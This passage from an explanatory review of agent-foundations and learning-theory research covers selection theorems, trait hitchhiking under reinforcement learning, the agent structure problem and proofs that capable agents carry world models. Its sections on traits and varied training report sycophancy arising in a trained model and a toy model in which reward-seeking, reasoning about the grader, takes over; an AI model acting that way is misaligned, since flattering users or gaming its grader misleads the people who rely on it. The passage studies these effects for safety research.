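| *w* has no effect | 0 | 0 |

Curvature can't distinguish the last two rows, but the learning coefficient can. This matters because large networks have many directions with no curvature.

### Staircases in a gridworld

None of this involves gradient descent, so whether it describes real training is an empirical question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. The theory predicts that training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, much as the weight in the table moves from A to B.

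The researchers tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid that an agent moves around. During training, they tracked the agent's regret and estimated the learning coefficient around the network's current parameters. As regret fell in sharp steps, the learning coefficient rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

This is encouraging for anyone who wants selection theorems about agents, because the researchers used ordinary gradient-based training and measured regret, which many results about agents are stated in terms of. But a gridworld is tiny, and the coefficient is a single number, so it can show that a policy has become more complex without showing what the agent has learned. Two agents could have the same coefficient even if one had learned a map of the grid and the other a long list of habits.

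### The objection from locality

Under the 2025 update to *The Plan*, a commenter disputed Wentworth's view that singular learning theory gives the right picture of how networks learn.

The commenter's reason was that Bayesian learning evaluates every point in parameter space on every example. Evolution and gradient descent use information from only a few small neighbourhoods and need far less computation, so the commenter expected real minds to learn that way too. A local learner might never reach the region with the best score, and its endpoint can depend on its path. In the example above, B has the better score after a million examples, but a network that has settled in A will move to B only if there is a path between them that training can follow.

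The commenter then estimated how long finding a solution might take. If the solution consists of 1,000 pieces of internal machinery that are useless until all are in place, a local learner gets no signal of progress and moves at random. The number of steps then grows like e^(1000*c*), where *c* is a constant that depends on the training method. If the learner can instead acquire the solution in chunks that each lower the loss a little, the time depends mainly on the largest chunk. With chunks of 50 pieces, it grows like e^(50*c*).

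For example, if *c* is 0.2, finding all 1,000 pieces at once would take about 10⁸⁷ steps. Finding them in twenty chunks of 50 would take about 22,000 steps per chunk, or about 440,000 in total.

The chunks don't have to be literal parts of the finished solution. In the commenter's example, a network reaches a solution with an effective parameter count of 120 by learning two separate chunks of 50 and then a chunk of 30 that joins them into one mechanism. With *c* at 0.2, this route takes about 44,000 steps, whereas learning the whole solution at once would take about 26 billion.

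Some problems, such as the commenter's example of subset parity, can't be broken up like this. Each input might be a string of 100 random bits, and the right answer is whether the number of ones at ten secret positions is odd or even. A learner that has found nine of the ten positions still gets only half the answers right, because the tenth bit is as likely to reverse the answer as not, so there is no gradual improvement in accuracy to guide it.

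A Bayesian learner would need little data to solve this problem. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so after 50 examples the right choice is probably the only one left. But the learner has to keep track of all 17 trillion candidates. Gradient descent doesn't have to track them, but according to the commenter the number of steps it needs is exponential in the size of the whole solution, so it never learns the answer if the subset is large enough.

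So the commenter thinks the size of a good region matters less than the size of its entrances. Researchers call a low-loss passage between two good regions a mode connection. The passage to a solution that adds a lot of complexity at once is very narrow, and exponentially harder to find than the passage to one that adds a little. The commenter proposed that a theory of learning should mainly study the geometry of these passages.

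The commenter admitted to not having worked out the mathematics or tested the idea, so the exponential formulas are best read as a plausible guess about how the difficulty grows. The parity example is a clear case in which training can't reach the best-scoring solution. The gridworld result doesn't help decide the matter, because a staircase would appear both if the network jumped to each new region as soon as its score became the lowest and if it picked up one learnable chunk after another. An experiment that separated the two would need a solution that has a low score but is hard for training to reach.

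The disagreement is also limited, since the commenter considers Watanabe's theory good preparation for the harder, local case. Wentworth's 2021 argument for broad optima already began from the fact that training moves in small steps. Under this objection, a selection theorem about which solution training favours must also show that training can reach that solution. The commenter notes that for agents that choose their own training data, even the landscape may change during training.

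### Counting the settings behind an interface

The learning coefficient does not describe what is inside the favoured region. In his sketch *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, Wentworth tries to get from counting parameters to internal structure. Statistical mechanics, a branch of physics, explains properties such as pressure by counting the arrangements of molecules compatible with them.

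The sketch's hypothetical example is training two electronic components, connected in series, so that a voltage near logical 0 comes out near 0 and a voltage near logical 1 comes out near 1. Interfaces at the input, between the components and at the output each specify which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1. The middle interface can be odd, with voltages below 0.5 or above 4.6 standing for 0 and voltages between 2.6 and 3.8 for 1, provided that the first component produces them and the second accepts them.

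Once the interfaces are fixed, any workable setting of the first component goes with any workable setting of the second. The numbers of settings therefore multiply, and their logarithms add:

*H*(all interfaces) = *H*₁(input, middle) + *H*₂(middle, output)

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are the logarithms of the numbers of settings that work for each component. The sketch predicts that training will end with a set of interfaces for which the total is close to its maximum.

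Suppose a strict interface between two components accepts only a narrow band of voltages. Perhaps 10 settings of the first component are precise enough to hit that band, and 1,000 settings of the second can handle what arrives, giving 10,000 working combinations. A looser interface might allow 200 settings of each, giving 40,000. By this reasoning, training will probably arrive at the looser interface, although it makes the second component's task harder.

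An agent's type signature includes what passes between its parts, so this sketch is closer to the programme's original aim than a result about loss alone. It also takes up a problem that Bushnaq and colleagues left open in 2024. Their argument about modules held the connections between modules fixed, whereas in this sketch selection determines the connections. But the sketch starts from two components that are already separated, so it doesn't explain why a network would have separate components. It also inherits the locality problem, since it assumes that training finds whatever is compatible with the most parameter settings.

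A commenter on the sketch also objected that real tasks are rarely compatible with many parameter settings, because a network can always use spare capacity to lower its loss slightly, if only by memorising more of its training data. By the end of training, almost none of the parameters would be free to vary. Another reader pointed out that a network with a single layer of 500 hidden units has at least 500! equivalent parameter settings, since the units can be put in any order. But this is true of every such network, so it can't be used to tell what a particular one has learned.

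The first commenter suggested counting separately for each input. If some of a network's parameters store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, those parameters could change without affecting the output on most inputs, which have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. Researchers could look for groups of parameters that are free to change on the same inputs and treat each group as one skill or one stored fact.

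In the 2025 update, Wentworth called the sketch an illustration of the kind of result he is looking for, and said it was probably not the right way to get it.

### Traits that hitchhike on reward

Other researchers have started from behaviour, which is easier to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the field lacks a "concise, predictive theory" that connects what people observe in training, such as sudden jumps in ability, to the individual updates that cause it.

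On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for part of this problem. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. The framework describes those pressures quantitatively, so that people can measure what they have mostly argued about in words. The researchers verified it on a range of training pipelines and models.

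A month earlier, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, had derived an exact equation for how common a trait becomes. They found that it was the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*]

*T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly an output shows it, and *ω* is the factor by which a training update changes the probability of that output. The first term is the covariance between *ω* and *s*, which is positive when outputs that show more of the trait tend to become more likely. The second term accounts for changes in how strongly the same output shows the trait. It is zero for a trait that people can judge from the text, such as politeness.

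Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question with equal probability. Four of the five right answers are polite, as is one of the five wrong answers. An update that rewards only correctness makes each right answer 20% more likely and each wrong one 20% less likely. The probability of a polite answer rises from 0.5 to 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.56, even though the update didn't reward politeness. This increase of 0.06 is exactly the covariance between politeness and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability.

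Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, which is well known in animal breeding. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

The researchers' main experiment concerned sycophancy. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from another person, and rewarded only correct answers. The share of correct suggestions varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, they measured how much incorrect suggestions changed the model's answers.

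| Suggestions correct in training | Effect of a wrong suggestion after training |
|---|---|
| No suggestions, 10% or 25% | near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | the model follows almost every one |

The total change calculated from the covariances differed from the measured change by less than 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows a wrong suggestion.

For a model that is bad at arithmetic, copying a suggestion that is right half the time works better than guessing among four options. The habit was unwanted, but it earned reward itself, so it is not quite the same as the foxes' ears, which were a by-product.

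In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons. They applied it to Qwen3.5-2B-Base and picked 15 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features: the five most strongly associated with reward before training, the five most strongly associated with failure, and five associated with neither. They then trained the model on mathematical word problems for 20 updates, changing only the layers after the one they were measuring, so that the same text would always activate the same features.

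Features linked to reward generally became more active, those linked to failure generally became less active, and those linked to neither stayed roughly the same. Across updates, the calculated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where a perfect match would give 1 for both.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the Price equation is true by algebra when a trait's definition stays fixed, so no experiment could refute it. The experiments do show that a manageable number of samples is enough to estimate the equation's terms in a real language model. This is useful because developers could track an unwanted trait throughout training and see how much of it each update adds.

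The equation can't predict the trait in advance, because computing *ω* requires the model from after the update as well as the one from before. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way of accounting for change, not of forecasting it. Forecasting is hard because a feature's connection with reward at the start was a poor guide to what happened later. Most of the features they studied levelled off after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy went on improving.

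Biologists have some results that set limits in advance. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a teaching article that collects known results, shows that spreading a new gene variant through a whole population takes −ln *p*₀ units of information, where *p*₀ is the variant's starting share. A variant that starts in one individual in a thousand takes 6.9 units, and one that starts in one in a million takes 13.8. Chance limits how many units a population can gain per generation. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) showed that the information a population gains is also bounded by its regret, here the fitness it loses because it hasn't yet adapted, even when the environment changes arbitrarily. They checked their bounds against experimental populations. These results are about genes, but comparable limits for gradient descent would be very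 useful selection theorems.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The reasoning builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, in which a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. How common the pattern becomes also depends on how likely it was to begin with. The model is explicitly about inputs and outputs, so saying that an AI has a motivation does not imply that any part of the network corresponds to it.

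*Physics of RL* models this with equations. It divides all attempts at a task into those in which the AI reasons about what will earn reward and those in which it relies on habits specific to the task. Each approach has a skill level that rises with use, and whichever currently scores better becomes more common. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts ahead and the habits don't catch up in time, or because it improves fast enough to overtake them.

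Transfer becomes important when there are many environments. Suppose that practice at reasoning about reward in one environment counts a tenth as much in every other, that habits don't transfer at all, and that the AI makes 20 practice attempts with each approach in every environment. With one environment, both approaches get 20 attempts' worth of practice. With 50, the habits for each environment still get only 20, while reward-seeking gets 20 plus a tenth of the 980 attempts made elsewhere, for a total of 118. That is almost six times as much effective practice.

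In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore start out very rare and still take over if there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it takes, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. Simulations with differing environments gave the same overall result, as long as reward-seeking was more skilful on average than the habits and transferred at least as well.

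The argument depends mostly on those two conditions. One reader of *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety should favour anything general, including the honest reasoning skills that developers want. The same reader wanted the model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If thinking about the grader helps only an AI that can already do the task, training might do better to improve the AI at the task. *Physics of RL* also lists several assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task through habit doesn't help an AI that is reasoning about reward.

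The available evidence doesn't test the forecast directly. In the o3 experiments, later versions sided more with their grader, but that was one training run, and nobody compared it with a less varied one. The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. That is compatible with the forecast, because the outcome in the toy model depends on how varied the training is and how common reward-seeking was beforehand.

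*Physics of RL* outlines a more direct experiment. Researchers would first train a small language model to reason about reward some of the time, and choose a set of environments in which such reasoning helps. They would then run reinforcement learning on differently sized subsets of these environments, and check whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower initial frequency when the subset is larger. They could also measure how well each skill transfers, which the toy model assumes.

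## 2022–2026: does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

Equations for how traits spread during training describe a model's behaviour but not its internal structure. The agent structure problem is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be structured like one. Scott Garrabrant posed it in 2019, and Wentworth linked it to the item on his 2021 list that he found most interesting. Wentworth expected the answer to be yes for large agents that evolve in complex enough environments. If so, developers could infer from such a system's record of good performance that there is a goal somewhere inside it to look for.

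Garrabrant left open what "agent-like" behaviour and architecture should mean. He asked whether anyone could define them so that the claim that the behaviour implies the architecture would be true, useful and faithful to the spirit of the question, and he mostly expected that nobody could. One candidate for the architecture was a system that has a world model and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

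### The giant lookup table

The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which pairs every possible history of observations with an action. A table filled in with an agent's choices would behave exactly like the agent without planning or predicting anything.

The problem with the table is its size. With 10 possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, and the table needs an entry for each. At one byte per entry, it would fill about 100 million one-terabyte drives, and every further step would multiply that by ten. A planner that makes the same choices might be a short program, because it works out each action only when it needs one.

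Garrabrant answered the counterexample differently, arguing that someone has to fill in the table and that running an agent may be the only way to find the right entries. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid this problem, because something still has to pick out the good one. He therefore widened the claim to say that the agent-like architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention.

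A commenter tested this claim on the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine in response to the same stimulus. The wasp may not plan, but natural selection arguably searched for its routine. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution. That makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for AI, because training is part of every network's causal history. If training counts as agent-like search, the wider claim could hold for a network that contains no goal.

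### What would count as an answer

In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered a prize for a version of the problem. The claim was that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching one as the system gets larger or more powerful. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) explained what Wentworth would accept as a solution.

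He wanted two separate parts: a search process that takes in a goal and returns a plan, and a world model that can be queried about the world. Each exchanges information with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface. A proof that a system merely acts as if it had these parts would not count, which rules out the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem. The proof must allow for environments with partly hidden state and an enormous number of states. The mathematics must also be able to describe neural networks or organisms without growing exponentially.

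Under Wentworth's criteria, a proof can use any one framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to cover all such frameworks. Otherwise someone could "disprove" the claim by allowing environments far stranger than ours, just as one can "prove" that learning is impossible.

A reader pointed out that the steering also had to be robust. An ordinary thermostat can hold a room's temperature against the weather, but holding it against a hostile civilisation trying to cool the room would take something much more like an agent. Wentworth added robustness as a requirement, having assumed it for so long that he hadn't noticed it was missing.

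Requiring robustness rules out several proposed counterexamples. A nuclear bomb does the same thing whatever surrounds it. A program that takes over computers through one security flaw stops working when someone fixes the flaw.

A harder counterexample is an agent that doesn't separate modelling from planning. It starts with a plan, then repeatedly samples possible models of the world and adjusts the plan to suit them, without ever storing a model of its overall beliefs. The commenter who proposed it argued that this agent would eventually reach the same plan as one with separate modelling and planning parts, though it would generally need more computation. If so, good performance alone doesn't require separate parts. The commenter thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version does require them.

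The same commenter gave a supporting example. A computer sends out simple robots every day and makes more copies of whichever collected the most of some resource. It is hard to say where this system keeps its world model. Suppose its engineers speed it up by training a predictor of how well each robot design would do, then searching for designs that the predictor rates highly. The predictor is clearly a world model and the search is clearly a planner, and both appeared because the engineers wanted to save time. Similarly, the Gooder Regulator theorem needed a penalty for storage to reach any conclusion about memory.

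### Why training might produce search

A few weeks earlier, Wentworth had explained in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) why he expected to find search in trained networks. He used "general-purpose search" to mean any process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it. Many of his readers instead pictured a program that lists possible plans and scores them, which is far too slow for hard problems.

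People usually plan differently. Someone who needs groceries might first find a free hour, then choose a shop near where they will be. Computer scientists call this relaxing the problem, which means ignoring most of the constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide. In a maze, an agent can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide which way to try first. Such guides depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so an agent can reuse them for many goals.

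He builds on his case for broad optima, in which he argued that training should favour compact solutions because they leave more parameters free to vary. Varied tasks also require general solutions, and a few general tools take up less room than many specialised ones. For example, a list of routes between every ordered pair of 1,000 towns has 999,000 entries, while a route-finder needs only a map and one procedure.

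Search also breaks problems into smaller problems of the same kind. For example, finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A search process that accepts any destination can solve both the whole problem and its parts, so Wentworth expected training to favour search with a changeable goal over search with its goal built in. His plan to "retarget the search" depends on trained systems having a goal that can be changed in this way.

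Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for search, disputed the claim about compactness. In his view, training favours small parameter values, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. If trained networks left most of their parameters free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. But he said they had managed only about a factor of two before performance fell dramatically.

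Lucius Bushnaq, of the modularity project, replied that a solution with half its directions free is already a very broad optimum. A free direction may also mix many parameters, so engineers can't necessarily delete one parameter for each free direction. He had some tentative mathematical evidence that small parameters and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said this could change his mind.

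Vendrov also thought the argument from subproblems applied only to networks that can loop, which excluded transformers. That objection is weaker now that language models write out long reasoning before answering, which lets them work through subproblems. Despite his objections, Vendrov became much more inclined to expect search in 2022, because Wentworth had shown that general methods for producing shortcuts exist.

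The argument makes search plausible but does not show that training produces it. The locality objection is that gradient descent has trouble finding anything that is useful only when complete, and a half-built search process may be useless. "Search" is also hard to define. According to *Searching for Search*, anyone who tries to generalise from textbook search algorithms soon finds that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

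### Altair's formalisation

In early 2024 Alex Altair led a team at AI Safety Camp that tried to formalise the question. They had too little time to find and prove a theorem, but *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes the objects that a theorem would need.

A policy here is anything that chooses actions, whether or not it is an agent. On each turn, the environment sends the policy an observation, which is 0 or 1. The policy updates its memory and sends back an action, also 0 or 1, and the environment moves to a new state.

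The next step is to run every policy in every environment of some class. The class has to be varied, because simple tricks can work in simple environments. For example, a robot that always follows the left wall will reach the end of a maze without loops, so its success isn't evidence of planning.

Each policy π then gets a score for its performance across all the environments up to time *t*. Altair defines POL(*t*, δ, *n*) as the set of policies that perform within δ of the ideal and whose description is no longer than *n*.

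The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. A complete table for *t* steps has 2 + 4 + … + 2^*t* = 2^(*t*+1) − 2 entries. At one bit per entry, a limit of a million bits allows an 18-step table (524,286 entries) but not a 19-step one (1,048,574 entries). A limit that is too strict would exclude the agents as well.

The last object is a function, struct(π), that measures how agent-like a policy's structure is, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of its values that chooses among those results. The hoped-for theorem is

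struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*) for every policy π in POL(*t*, δ, *n*)

where ε goes to zero as the running time grows and the shortfall in performance shrinks. Someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

| Part of the theorem | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| How policies and environments interact | Defined |
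| The class of environments | Open, except that it must be varied |
| The measure of performance | Open, with expected utility as the natural candidate |
| Description length | Depends on a definition of policies that Altair leaves open |
| struct(π) | Only the scale from 0 to 1 |
| ε goes to zero | A hope |

Altair says plainly that this isn't even a conjecture, because a conjecture needs terms precise enough to make it true or false.

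The largest gap in the argument concerns policies that fall between tables and planners. The length limit rules out tables, but a rule such as "keep to the left wall" is shorter than any planner, and a sizeable collection of such rules may be too. Altair expects agents to outperform rules of thumb over long runs, but he allows that some family of policies might perform perfectly without agent structure.

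Altair would find a disproof just as exciting. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, the research group he went on to build, argues that a disproof would be good news for safety, because there could then be reliable, high-performing systems that aren't agents and so are less dangerous. That doesn't follow, because the premise is that these systems reliably steer the world across many environments, and a system that steers the world somewhere terrible is dangerous however it is built.

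### What Dovetail has proved

Dovetail's first fellowship, which started in late 2024, paid four people for about 1,000 hours of work in total. They wrote four explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair explained why there were no papers: "I don't think we got any results yet". He added that his own three years of research hadn't produced a paper either. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, then gave the group a grant, which it used to recruit another round of fellows (Dovetail, 2025).

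That round produced two theorems, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, which lists talks on both in early 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an existing theorem about world models to agents that act randomly or can't observe their whole environment.

The other theorem addresses the agent structure problem directly. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (Cross, 2026) models each policy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads the history so far and the current goal one symbol at a time, then takes the action assigned to the state it ends in.

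The environment is a series of finite worlds, each containing the one before, with a finite set of goals for each. A policy's performance in a world is the sum of its chances of success over all starting points and goals. A policy's structure can't be inferred from its performance in one world, because a large enough lookup table can get arbitrarily close to the best possible score there. Cross therefore looks at robustness, meaning how fast performance grows as the worlds get larger.

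A lookup table has finitely many entries, so it needs a default action for any situation it doesn't list. Suppose each new layer of the world adds 10 tasks, but repeating a single action solves only 5 tasks in total, however large the world gets, because nearly all tasks require a mixture of actions.

| Layers | Tasks | Always the same action | Table covering the first 100 layers | General rule that always works |
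|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 | at most 1,005 | 10,000 |

Where a lookup table has no entry, it does no better than its default action. A policy that is more robust than every single-action policy therefore can't be a lookup table.

So at least two actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can do this only if it has cycles, which let inputs of any length end at the same action. Cross concludes that the machine has at least two "classifying" cycles, although a single cycle that passes through states with different actions can count as both.

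This is an inference from behaviour to structure, but the structure is slight. A machine that alternates between left and right whatever happens also has such a loop, and nobody would call it an agent. Cross agrees that the feature is far from agent structure, and suggests adding assumptions about the environment until robust policies must contain something like a world model, a search process or a representation of values. The theorem also applies only as the worlds grow without limit, so it doesn't constrain a policy in any one finite world.

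### The objection that the theorems stay at toy scale

Cross's theorem illustrates a complaint about the whole programme, that its results may not apply to real systems. The theorem assumes finite worlds that the policy can fully observe, and it doesn't model training. The modularity team's networks had fewer than twenty nodes, and the agent in Wentworth and Lorell's toy coherence theorem sees the whole state of the world. Some idealisations may be impossible to meet. *World Models in Pieces*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment. If nothing anyone builds will meet the assumptions, a correct proof gives no information about real systems, and more theorems of the same kind won't help.

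Altair answered this kind of criticism in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), named after the field that studies mathematically what agents are. He wrote that being asked about his planned experiments feels like "someone asking me why I haven't soldered up a prototype". Powerful agents don't exist yet, creating one to study would be too dangerous, and he thinks existing models don't display what he wants to understand. He also thinks researchers already know the underlying laws, such as how learning algorithms work, and need to understand what follows from them.

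His main comparison is with computer science. Alan Turing worked out what machines can compute without running experiments, and researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Cosmologists also explained the early universe in great detail, though they could never intervene in it.

The longest reply came from an anonymous commenter who doesn't work on AI safety. The commenter argued that for every simple model that captures a complicated system, a great many others look just as good but fail to capture it, and only observation can distinguish them. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The commenter added that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, and that nobody has an equally tidy theory of what makes people happy or start-ups succeed.

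The commenter also disputed the claim that there is nothing to experiment on, because humans are intelligent and somewhat agentic, and so are current AI models, which are cheap to test. A theory that covers neither gives little reason for confidence about the first AGI. The commenter quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first AGIs to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no clearly separate goal. If he is right, the systems that matter most may lack the structure these theorems describe.

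Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's on simultaneity, Turing machines and information theory, and added that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic replied that the successful theories were later tested and corrected by experiment. Both points are compatible with starting from mathematics, so the two sides disagree mainly about how long a theory may go without a test.

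The comparison with Turing is weaker than it looks, because the agent structure problem concerns what selection will probably produce, and that depends on how selection works. Turing asked what any machine could compute, and the answer doesn't depend on which machines people build. The laws of training may be known, but theorists still disagree about which solutions gradient descent can reach, and experiments on small networks could help settle that. Altair's claim that existing models don't show the phenomenon has also become harder to defend since coding agents came into wide use in early 2026.

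Agents may not share a single structure. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by someone deeply involved in the field, compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, but work through many different mechanisms. The essay also expresses doubt that an elegant, complete theory of agents with limited resources exists. If agents vary in the same way as living things, a function like struct(π) might rate one kind of agent highly and miss others.

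### What a result beyond toy scale would need

Wentworth's conditions from 2022 and Altair's hope for a bound at a definite running time provide a standard to hold results to.

| Requirement | Cross's theorem |
|---|---|
| The conclusion concerns internals | Yes, loops in the machine |
| The environment can hide part of its state | No |
| The framework can describe neural networks | Only as machines with astronomically many states |
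| The structure is characteristic of agents | No |
| The result applies after finite experience | No |

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), by researchers outside Dovetail, handles hidden state better, but stresses that different tests select for different structures.

A language model is far too small to be a complete lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-pieces, there are 2.5 billion possible two-piece inputs, but a billion parameters at 16 bits each could store only about a billion answers. The model might instead work as a huge collection of partial tables and rules of thumb, and a useful theorem would have to distinguish such a collection from a planner at a fixed size.

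It would also need a measure of structure that researchers can calculate for a trained network, and a prediction that could fail. They might train one group of networks on a single maze and another on mazes that keep changing, and use the theorem to predict how much search each group contains. They could then look for the part of a network that represents the destination and alter it. That one change should make a network with general-purpose search head for the new destination, even in a maze it has never seen, whereas a collection of rules would probably need many changes.

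Altair has told a commenter that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the commenter asked to see some of those predictions.

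## 2024–2026: proofs that capable agents carry world models

Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved two results close to what Wentworth had asked for in 2021, including the theorem about world models that Cifuentes extended. Both use how well an agent performs to derive what it must have learned about its environment. The researchers weren't part of Wentworth's programme, though both papers cite his complaint that a "model" in the good regulator theorem can be trivial.

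The proofs also address an old argument in AI. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent machine needs no internal model because it can keep consulting the world itself. Developers have since built capable agents without designing a world model into them, but it remained possible that these agents had learned one anyway.

### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions after its environment changes. They describe the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables, and receives a score.

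For example, a courier might choose each morning between a bicycle and a van. In a traffic jam, the bicycle beats the van by 3 points on a dry day and by 1 point in the rain. On clear roads, it loses by 1 point on a dry day and by 3 in the rain. Past records show that rain and jams tend to occur together, but not which causes the other. The direction of causation matters if the city suddenly bans private cars, because the ban will end the jams but not the rain.

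The theorem concerns what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or change it by a rule that ignores all the other variables. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. It knows what the change is but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is the shortfall in its expected score after the change.

Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, that traffic does not affect the rain, and that jams occur on 80% of rainy days and 40% of dry days. An observer who knows the scores but none of these probabilities can work them out from the choices of a courier who always decides optimally. The observer describes a hypothetical morning to the courier. Someone makes it rain and, with probability *q*, leaves the traffic to respond. Otherwise, they also clear the roads. The courier knows *q* but must choose before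 finding out which has happened.

When *q* is 1, the bicycle's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the courier takes the bicycle. When *q* is 0, the advantage is −3 and the courier takes the van. The switch comes where

0.2*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 0

which gives *q* ≈ 0.938. The observer sees only the switch, but can run the calculation backwards to find the 0.2 and then the 80%. Three more series of questions give the rest.

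| With probability *q*, someone creates | Otherwise, someone creates | Courier switches at *q* = | Observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | rain and clear roads | 0.938 | 80% chance of a jam |
| dry weather | rain and clear roads | 0.833 | 40% chance of a jam |
| a jam | rain and clear roads | 0.556 | 30% chance of rain |
| clear roads | dry weather and a jam | 0.652 | 30% chance of rain |

Changing the weather changes the traffic, but not the reverse, so the courier's choices reveal the direction of causation as well as the probabilities.

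Richens and Everitt proved that the same approach recovers the whole causal network behind the score in almost all environments. The exceptions require a precise coincidence. For example, a variable might affect only how widely another varies, leaving the expected score unchanged, so it never affects the best decision.

The agent doesn't have to be optimal. If the courier's regret can be as high as 0.1 points, the first switch could come anywhere between 0.906 and 0.969, and the observer can only place the chance of a jam between 77% and 83%. That is still clearly different from 40%, but the observer couldn't detect the link if rain raised the chance of a jam only from 79% to 80%. For small regrets, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret.

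Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions for any way of scoring outcomes in that environment. Richens and Everitt suggest that this might help explain how training on a narrow objective can produce broad abilities. They also ran the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one binary decision and two hidden binary variables, and confirmed that it can find the causal network.

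The proof makes demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and an agent that copes with fewer may know only part of the network. The agent's decision also must not affect the score by changing the environment. That fits a courier checking the weather but excludes most robots and game-playing agents. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this second restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up whose title indicates that the result holds "even under mediation", meaning even when the decision affects the score through the environment.

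### Recovering probabilities from bets

In *General agents contain world models* (cited in some later papers as *General agents need world models*), Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned to agents that act over many steps and can pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here means a set of estimates of those probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be.

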